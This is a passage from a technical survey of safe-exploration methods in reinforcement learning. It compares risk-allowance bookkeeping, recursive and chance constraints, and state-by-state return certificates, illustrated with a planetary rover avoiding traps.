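Replanning does no harm if each new plan continues the old one. In the stay-or-jump example, every plan made at home gives the same policy, jumping with probability 1/81, so the return probability stays at the planned 0.9. Replanning can do harm when the agent takes risks now under a plan that requires caution later, because the next plan may not require that caution. Replanning may also help with late traps. An agent that plans to enter a trap 390 steps from now might make the same plan at each later step, and so never enter the trap.

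The printed version of Algorithm 1 also resets home to the agent's current state each time it replans. This is harmless at $\delta = 1$, because an agent that can undo each step with certainty can retrace its whole route to the original base. At $\delta = 0.98$, each step may have a 2% chance of being irreversible, and if these risks are independent, the agent can retrace 50 such steps only 36% of the time.

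The moving home also hides the damage. After a slide into a crater, the crater floor becomes home and exploration continues with no sign of a problem. With a fixed home, the program would have no solution, which would at least alert the operators.

The crudest remedy is to divide the allowance among the plans. The bound for $H = 1$ limits the return probability each plan can lose at its first step to $(1-\delta)/\gamma$. To keep the total within 0.02 over 15,000 steps, $1-\delta$ would have to be about 1.3 in a million. This wastes most of the allowance, because an agent that takes a safe step cannot save the unused share for a later, more valuable risk.

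### Carrying the allowance forward

A better approach is to track how much of the allowance remains, but it isn't obvious what should count as spending it. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an example that Haviv published in 1996. A process must spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average across runs. With probability one half, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states and the agent has no choices. Otherwise, it reaches a state $y$, where the agent can choose $a$, for a reward of 10 per step, or $b$, for 20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states.

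Seen from the start, $b$ breaks the limit because the average of 20% and 10% is 15%, so the agent must plan to choose $a$. But if it replans under the same limit after reaching $y$, $b$ gives only 10%, so it switches to $b$. Haviv objected that this violates Bellman's principle, the idea that the rest of an optimal plan should still be optimal at every state the agent reaches.

Chong and colleagues reply that the plan remains optimal at $y$ if the limit changes on the way there. The plan exceeds the original limit by 7.5 percentage points in the other region, which is equally likely, so at $y$ the agent must stay 7.5 points below that limit, at 5%. They prove a general version of this rule, so an agent that replans with the adjusted limit has no reason to abandon its original plan.

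They also concede that Haviv would probably not be satisfied. At $y$, the agent gives up the better option to make up for bad luck that it already knows it has escaped. The adjustment can also go wrong in the other direction. In their "squander or save" example, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average. If they lose a lottery, as they almost certainly will, a cautious choice keeps the share at 20%. If the chance of winning is 5%, the adjusted limit after a win is

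$$\frac{0.30 - 0.95 \times 0.20}{0.05} = 2.2.$$

A share of time cannot exceed 1, so an agent that wins is free to waste everything. Carrying the allowance forward in this way makes the plans consistent, but they can still include reckless actions in unlikely branches.

Chow and Pavone build the adjustment into the planning by adding the remaining limit to the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and divides the remaining limit among the possible next states. The resulting plan stays optimal at every later step. They apply the method to a similar lottery with a 10% chance of winning and report that the optimal plan is to save whether one wins or loses. But under their own equations, squandering after a win scores better and uses only $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$ of a limit of 0.3.

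Haviv suggested imposing the limit on every run. In his example this leaves no feasible policy, because half of the runs enter the region with 20%. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the agent's decisions affect. Here, the regions that follow $a$ and $b$ get separate limits, and the region reached only by chance gets none. The agent then chooses $b$, both from the start and at $y$. However, someone has to decide which losses the agent could have avoided, and the other losses no longer count.

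For the return requirement in a known model, $v^*$ makes this decision. The avoidable risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\kappa(s,a) = v^*(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v^*(s'),$$

which is zero for the best way home and positive for anything worse. Suppose the agent starts at home with an allowance of 0.02, subtracts $\kappa$ for every action it takes, and never takes an action that costs more than it has left. Good luck earns no refund. The average of $v^*(S_t)$ falls by exactly the average amount spent, so the agent's expected return probability is at least 0.98 at every step, without discounting and however often it replans.

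With this rule, the agent explores only one of the passages with a 2% risk. It can't deliberately strand itself in an unlikely branch, because that would add a whole unit of avoidable risk. The passage it explores could still strand it, but no run contains more than 0.02 of avoidable risk.

To use the allowance well, the planner has to include the remaining amount in the state, which makes the problem about 100 times larger if it tracks 100 levels. It also has to round every deduction up to the next level so that it never underestimates the risk, so 100 moves with tiny risks could use up the whole allowance.

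### Recursive constraints

Ho and colleagues instead require the plan to respect the original limit after every history that the agent might observe. If $d_t$ is the remaining limit and $C_t$ the expected cost of the current step, then

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C_t}{\gamma},$$

and the expected cost of the rest of the plan must never exceed $d_t$. In a simplified version of the cave with no discounting, a rover that has just seen rocks still has its full limit of 5, so it may not take a tunnel with an expected cost of 8. Good luck in other runs no longer helps. Ho and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal if the constraint can be met at all, which removes the random wandering of ordinary constrained policies.

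In this version of the cave, the best policy under the recursive constraint earns 10, compared with 12 under the expected limit. Replanning with an updated allowance, but without recursive constraints, earns only 6.12, because the rover sets out on a plan that relies on taking tunnel A and has to abandon that plan after seeing rocks. It would have earned more by allowing for this from the start.

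In four larger problems, the recursive policies never exceeded the limit but earned between 2% and 39% less than the standard ones. Some of this gap may come from the search method. In one problem, Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it no longer constrained the policy, and their algorithm still found a policy with a value of only 15.3, compared with 24.0 for an ordinary solver. The algorithm may also run forever without finding an acceptable policy.

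The recursion fits the return requirement poorly if applied directly. Suppose each state is either a trap or has a guaranteed way home, and the agent can see when it has fallen into a trap. After a fall at step $t$, the discounted expected loss is $\gamma^t$, which the recursion compares with $1-\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.98$, the agent therefore may not take even the smallest risk of falling before step 390, but may do anything afterwards. Dividing by $\gamma$ at each step makes the remaining limit grow as the bound on $L_H$ does. A designer who wants a recursive constraint on return should leave out the discounting and count each risk against the agent when it takes it, as the rule with $\kappa$ does.

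### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

To keep every run within a budget, the agent has to know how much it has already spent. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example with a budget of 0.5, where a run ends as soon as the agent overspends. One action costs exactly 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.5. Another has an expected cost within the budget but sometimes overspends, which ends the run and lowers the action's expected reward to 0.4. Algorithms that consider only the expected cost choose the second action. In another example, the best action in a given state depends on how much of the budget is left.

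McMahan and Zhu point out that ending the run is not enough to keep the agent within budget. The agent keeps whatever it earned before overspending, so it still has an incentive to take risks.

Their own method adds the accumulated cost to the state and deletes every action that might take the total above the budget. The result is an ordinary MDP without constraints, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. This suits a rover whose way home depends on its battery, because its state must include the remaining charge anyway. The same square may be a trap when the battery is low but not when it is full.

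The number of possible totals can double with every step. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because it contains the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. With two budgets, finding any policy that stays within both is NP-hard. Their exact method took about a minute for a problem with only 15 steps.

If a small overshoot is acceptable, rounding the running total down makes the problem much easier. McMahan and Zhu solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds when they allowed the agent to exceed the budget by at most 10%. A designer can rule out any overshoot by running the same method with a slightly smaller budget, but this may greatly reduce the reward, because an action that exactly fits the original budget would exceed the smaller one.

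An at-all-times constraint is usually too strict for traps. If entering a trap costs 1 and the budget is 0, the agent may take only actions that have no chance of leading to a trap. This is the requirement at $\delta = 1$, and no policy can meet it if every move carries a small risk of a breakdown.

### Limiting the chance of ever failing

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this probability is never greater than the expected number of visits to unsafe states. A linear program can limit that expected number instead, which gives an inner approximation of the chance constraint. The approximation is very poor for traps, because an agent that falls in at step 10 of 100 makes about 90 unsafe visits. Counting only entries avoids this problem.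 A run can enter the set of all traps only once, so the expected number of entries equals the probability of ever falling in. The expected number of entries is also linear in the visit counts. If the mission has a fixed length, the program needs separate variables for each step.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) show in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* that policies under joint chance constraints may fail on purpose. Suppose an agent must succeed with probability at least 25%. One action has zero cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The policy with the lowest expected cost chooses each action with probability 50%, using the failing action to reduce cost while still meeting the 25% requirement exactly.

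Schmid and colleagues remove this incentive by counting only the costs of successful runs. In the example, always trying is then also optimal and succeeds 50% of the time. But if every successful run counted, the agent could lower its average cost by crashing whenever a run's cost became high. They therefore let the optimiser leave out high-cost successful runs too, provided that the runs it still counts meet the required success probability.

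The test used a simulated robot that had to get past obstacles and reach a target with a probability of 0.6. Under the standard formulation, failed runs had an average cost below 1, mostly because the robot stayed near its starting point. With the new objective, the cost of successful runs fell by 1% to 24%, depending on the course. The average cost of all runs rose by 1% to 27% because the robot now tried to reach the target in runs where it would previously have given up.

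An explorer has a similar incentive if it can earn rewards inside a trap. If a rover transmits its data, those rewards count even if it never returns. If it has to bring samples home, the designer should count rewards only from runs that return, and the planner then has to track how much the rover has collected.

As in McMahan and Zhu's method, the state must include the running total. For a robot moving in two dimensions, Schmid and colleagues used a grid of 50 by 50 positions and 225 cost levels, which gives 562,500 states. Solving for one value of the Lagrange multiplier took 80 to 110 seconds, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but in their tests it took 91 to 132 minutes and found worse policies on three of the four courses.

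Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget. This probability depends on the whole distribution of the total cost, so it is generally not linear in the occupancy measure. They compute it with a table that has an entry for each state, remaining budget and time step. Rounding the budget down and every cost up ensures that the table never underestimates the risk.

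With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget of 1, the rounding in their theorem requires the table to have at least 12,800 budget levels and 1,407 time steps, or about 18 million entries for each state of the original problem.

Lu and Yi show that learning to satisfy a chance constraint requires, up to logarithmic factors, only the minimum amount of data that the problem's reward and safety margins allow. Their theorem assumes a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy among those that satisfy the constraint, and they do not claim that this can be done in polynomial time. A chance constraint alone also doesn't limit the risk that accumulates over repeated replanning. If each new plan may fail with probability 2%, the agent in the earlier example can still explore a risky passage at every step, so here too the remaining risk allowance has to carry over from one plan to the next.

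## Methods that certify the way back state by state

Another family of methods certifies states individually instead of using expected totals. The agent moves only within a set of certified states and adds a new state only if it can reach that state safely and return. In the strongest versions, one set of confidence bounds covers the whole run, so replanning does not increase the allowed risk. However, the agent cannot accept a small risk for a large gain, and its designer has to assume more about the environment in advance.

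### The return operator

Turchetta and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016, partly to avoid solving a large linear program again at every step. Their agent knows where each action leads, and each action has only one outcome. It has to learn a safety function $g$, which must stay at or above a threshold everywhere the agent goes. For a rover, $g$ can be the drop in height along a move, so that steep climbs fall below the threshold and descents do not. (Each move then counts as a state of its own.)

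The agent can't test a state by entering it, so it has to infer the state's safety from measurements elsewhere. This works only if $g$ is smooth. Turchetta and colleagues assume that $g$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a known amount $L$ per unit of distance. They model it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives each state an estimate and a standard deviation. Measurements in one place then narrow the bounds on $g$ nearby. The agent also needs a starting set of connected states that it knows to be safe.

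Let $S$ be the states that the current bounds show to be safe, $C$ the certified set, and $f(s,a)$ the state to which action $a$ leads. The return operator is

$$R(S,C) = C \cup \{\, s \in S : f(s,a) \in C \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

The return operator starts with the certified set $C$ and adds every state in the safe set $S$ from which one move leads into $C$. Applying it again adds states two moves away, and so on until nothing changes. A state in $S$ joins $C$ if the agent can reach it in one move from $C$ and the repeated return operator includes it.

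Suppose a rover has certified home and a crater's rim, and can move back and forth between them. One route from the rim goes to a ledge, then a ramp, then home. Another goes to a pit, then a tunnel, then home. The rover's measurements show every state except the tunnel to be safe.

1. The ramp has a move to home, so the return operator adds it.
2. The ledge has a move to the ramp, so the operator adds it next.
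3. The pit's only exit leads to the tunnel, which is not in $S$, so the operator stops.

The rover can reach the ledge and the pit in one move from the certified set. Only the ledge has a way back, so the operator adds it first and adds the ramp in the next round. It leaves out the pit, even though the rover can stand there safely. If measurements from the ramp later show that the tunnel is safe, the operator adds the tunnel and then the pit, and the rover may enter the pit.

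A method without this test could strand the rover. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) certifies only that the agent can keep obeying its safety constraints forever, which a rover could do while stranded at the bottom of the pit.

### What the certificate promises

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every state the agent visits is safe. The agent also eventually certifies everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This resembles the earlier requirement of a high return probability in most models, but with the return probability set to 1. The model may be wrong with a small probability, but if the bounds hold, return is certain.

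The bounds must be very wide to hold for a whole run. For 525 measurements and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem's formula puts them more than 600 standard deviations from the estimate. In their Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed the formula's scaling factor at 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations. A Gaussian variable falls further than that below its mean about 8% of the time. They say this choice aims for safety at each iteration separately. They did add a separate margin by treating climbs above 25 degrees as unsafe, although the rover can manage 30.

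All the tests used a single site. In 525 iterations, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the return test, it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With the return test but no safety function, it crossed the edge of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The rover covered only a small part of the area when it always measured the most uncertain certified move, whether or not the result could enlarge the certified set.

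### When a move can slip

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the return operator to random transitions with known probabilities. A state qualifies if some action has a chance of making progress towards the certified set and no chance of leaving the set of candidates. After each full pass, the states that qualified become the new candidates and the calculation starts again, until a pass removes no states.

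The repetition matters if the rover can slip on its way from the ledge. Suppose it reaches the ramp with probability 0.9 and slides into the pit with probability 0.1. On the first pass, the ledge survives because the ramp and the pit are both safe candidates and the ramp leads home, but the pit fails. On the second pass, the pit is no longer a candidate, so the ledge fails too. The ramp still has a way home, but the rover can't reach it without crossing the ledge, so the certified set does not grow.

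If a slip only left the rover on the ledge, the ledge would pass, because the rover could keep trying. The probability of the slip makes no difference in either case. A one-in-a-million chance of sliding into the pit rules out the ledge just as a one-in-ten chance does. In terms of the two-step program for known dynamics, the operator finds the states where $v^* = 1$ when the rover is restricted to safe states. By contrast, a linear program with $\delta = 0.98$ could let the rover use the ledge.

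Shinde and colleagues tested the method in 80 runs on eight simulated maps. The robot made its intended move 35% of the time and otherwise slipped to one of two neighbouring squares. It reached the goal in every run without entering an unsafe state. An earlier method that treats moves as deterministic reached the goal in 35% of runs and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%. With no failures in 80 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%.

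The version for continuous positions checks only that the likely landing places are safe. It drops the return test because tracking complicated sets in a continuous space is too hard. Over 425 runs, the robot reached the goal 70% of the time and violated the safety limit 7% of the time, compared with 42% and 50% for the deterministic method. A variant that lowers its confidence requirement whenever it gets stuck reached the goal in 88% of runs and violated the limit in 10%.

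Shinde and colleagues also had a simulated robot arm push past objects of unknown weight without tipping them over. The more cautious of two settings succeeded in 76% of 55 runs, with no violations. Return is not guaranteed here either, because an object that moves can block the way back.

### Practising where a fall does no harm

Often the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities either. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) has the agent learn them from similar situations. For example, a tightrope walker can practise on a rope close to the ground before crossing between two towers. If each action shifts the walker's position in the same way on both ropes, the walker can learn from the low rope what will happen on the high one.

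The designer has to supply the analogy as two functions. One matches the outcomes of two state-action pairs, such as a given change of position on each rope. The other limits how much the probabilities of matched outcomes can differ in total. The agent can then use its counts from one state-action pair to estimate the outcome probabilities of the other, so it can run the many trials it needs on a pair where they are harmless.

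No number of trials can show that an outcome is impossible, only that it is rare. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a number $\tau$ such that every possible transition has probability at least $\tau$. Ruling out a fall at 99% confidence then takes 90 practice steps without one if $\tau = 0.05$, and about 4,600 if $\tau = 0.001$. The transition probabilities of the two situations must also differ by at most $\tau/4$ in total.

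The algorithm first plans the best route to its goal under the most favourable plausible model. If it has certified every state-action pair along that route, it follows the route. Otherwise it gathers data from certified pairs that could help certify the missing ones, including those on the way back. A pair belongs to the safe set only if some policy returns to the starting set with probability 1 without taking a dangerous action.

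Roderick and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They contrast this with guaranteeing each step separately, which lets the risk accumulate, as it does under repeated replanning.

Roderick and colleagues also prove that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is polynomial, but the bound is very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a permitted loss of 0.1, the theorem requires at least ten billion trials of each state-action pair, multiplied by the number of states and an unspecified constant. They say that they did not aim for a tight bound, and they used more realistic settings in their experiments.

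In a grid of islands surrounded by danger, their algorithm never entered a dangerous state. Three standard exploration methods, which also used the analogies, entered 85, 915 and 5,016 on average. In a platform game, where a jump can doom the agent several steps before it lands, their algorithm again entered none, while the three standard methods averaged 83, 768 and 542.

The guarantee can't be trusted if an analogy is wrong, and the agent can't independently check an analogy before relying on it. The method also can't start if every action carries some small risk of a fatal breakdown, because then no safe starting set exists.

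### A policy for escaping

Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, also let the agent learn random transitions, but without analogies. They call a state "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. The agent then uses separate policies for different purposes:

- The exploitation policy earns reward within the known states.
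- The exploration policy heads for an unknown state. Once there, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least.
- The escape policy returns to the known states before the agent overspends its cost budget.

The agent plans its escape for the worst model in a set that contains the true one with high probability. It also assumes every step in an unknown state incurs the maximum cost. In one of Bossens and Bishop's examples, the maximum cost per step is 1, $\gamma = 0.98$ and the total budget is 25. After reserving part of the budget for the known states, the agent has 17.5 left, enough for about 21 steps at the maximum cost. It can get from any state to any other in three steps on average, so it may try unfamiliar actions for 18 steps before turning back.

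That average of three steps is the diameter. The guarantee requires the diameter to be finite and small enough for the agent to escape in time, even in the worst plausible model. E4 therefore assumes that a way back exists from every state, which may not be true when the environment has traps.

The budget alone would not keep the agent out of a trap, because discounting limits the cost of being stuck forever to 50 in this example. If an agent had a one-in-three chance of getting stuck and otherwise escaped after one step, its expected cost would be about 17.3, which is within budget. Bossens and Bishop state in a lemma that the agent spends no more than the planned number of steps in unknown states. But the budget and the diameter both concern averages, so a single escape can take longer.

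If the assumptions hold, then with high probability the *expected* discounted cost stays within budget throughout learning, and the agent finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. The weaknesses of expected limits apply here too, including that good runs can offset bad ones. The polynomial is again very large. With 100 states and the other values from the example, the formula requires around $10^{24}$ visits before a state counts as known, ignoring an unspecified constant.

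E4 can use an occupancy-measure linear program to plan within the known states. The program as printed omits the flow constraints, so an implementation has to add them. Bossens and Bishop advise against using the program to plan the escape from unknown states, because it doesn't account for uncertain transitions and the agent may stay in those states longer than expected.

### Cheaper certificates

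The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only a few stored sums for nearby states, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has. The method keeps Turchetta and colleagues' reachability and return tests, which still have to run over the map.

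The agent is proven to avoid all unsafe states with a chosen probability, provided that transitions are known and deterministic, the starting set is safe, and a limit $L$ on how fast safety can change is known. Averaging over neighbours introduces an error that more data can't remove. With the paper's settings on a Mars map of 40 by 40 squares, ten measurements in a neighbourhood leave an error bound of about 0.15 on the slope (as a ratio of height to distance). The agent must also allow for the slope to change by up to 0.08 from one square to the next. With both allowances, it can certify a neighbouring square against the 29-degree safety limit only if the estimated slope where it has measured is below about 18 degrees.

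On this map, exploration took 0.79 seconds with the new method and 10.73 with an older one based on Gaussian processes. The older method had one safety violation and the new method had none. Murali and colleagues report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for the older method. But the map has only 1,600 squares, a sixth of them unsafe, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The older method also stops enlarging its certified set early by design. The difference in speed is therefore better supported than the difference in coverage.

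The experiment doesn't test the return operator either, because the rover can always go back the way it came. Every move on the grid can be reversed, and a square's safety depends only on its slope, not on the direction of travel. In Turchetta and colleagues' test, safety depended on direction, so a rover could enter the crater safely and have no safe way out.

### Choosing between certificates and linear programs

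A state-by-state certificate gives a stronger guarantee than a linear program if moves are predictable and the rover can judge the ground from nearby. Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation is such a case, because the terrain heights determine where each move leads. If every move carries some risk of a breakdown, no state can be certified as having a guaranteed return, but a linear program can still keep the average risk low.

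| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Random transitions | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program with penalty σ | Return probability of at least δ for each plan, averaged over recall time, chance and belief | The belief is right | Yes, through the belief | Return problem and linear program at every step; 5.9 seconds for 5,000 squares at δ = 0.98 |
| Linear program with worst-case penalty ε | Return probability of at least δ for each plan in every plausible model, averaged over recall time and chance | The true model is within the error bounds | Yes, within the bounds | About the same per plan, but needs much more data |
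| Turchetta and colleagues | With high probability, every visited state is safe and has a way back | Known transitions, smooth safety function, safe start | No | Gaussian process and graph search |
| Shinde and colleagues, finite version | The same, with return certain despite slips | Known probabilities, smooth safety function, safe start | Yes, if known | Gaussian process and repeated passes over the states |
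| Roderick and colleagues | With high probability, no dangerous action in the whole run and certain return | Correct analogies, known $\tau$, safe start | Yes, learned | Replanning as data arrive; polynomial but very large bound on poor steps |
| Bossens and Bishop | With high probability, expected cost stays within budget | Small finite diameter, model set contains the truth | Yes, learned | Worst-case planning; polynomial but very large bound on visits |
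| Murali and colleagues | With high probability, every visited state is safe and has a way back | Known transitions, known $L$, safe start | No | Constant time per measurement, plus graph search |
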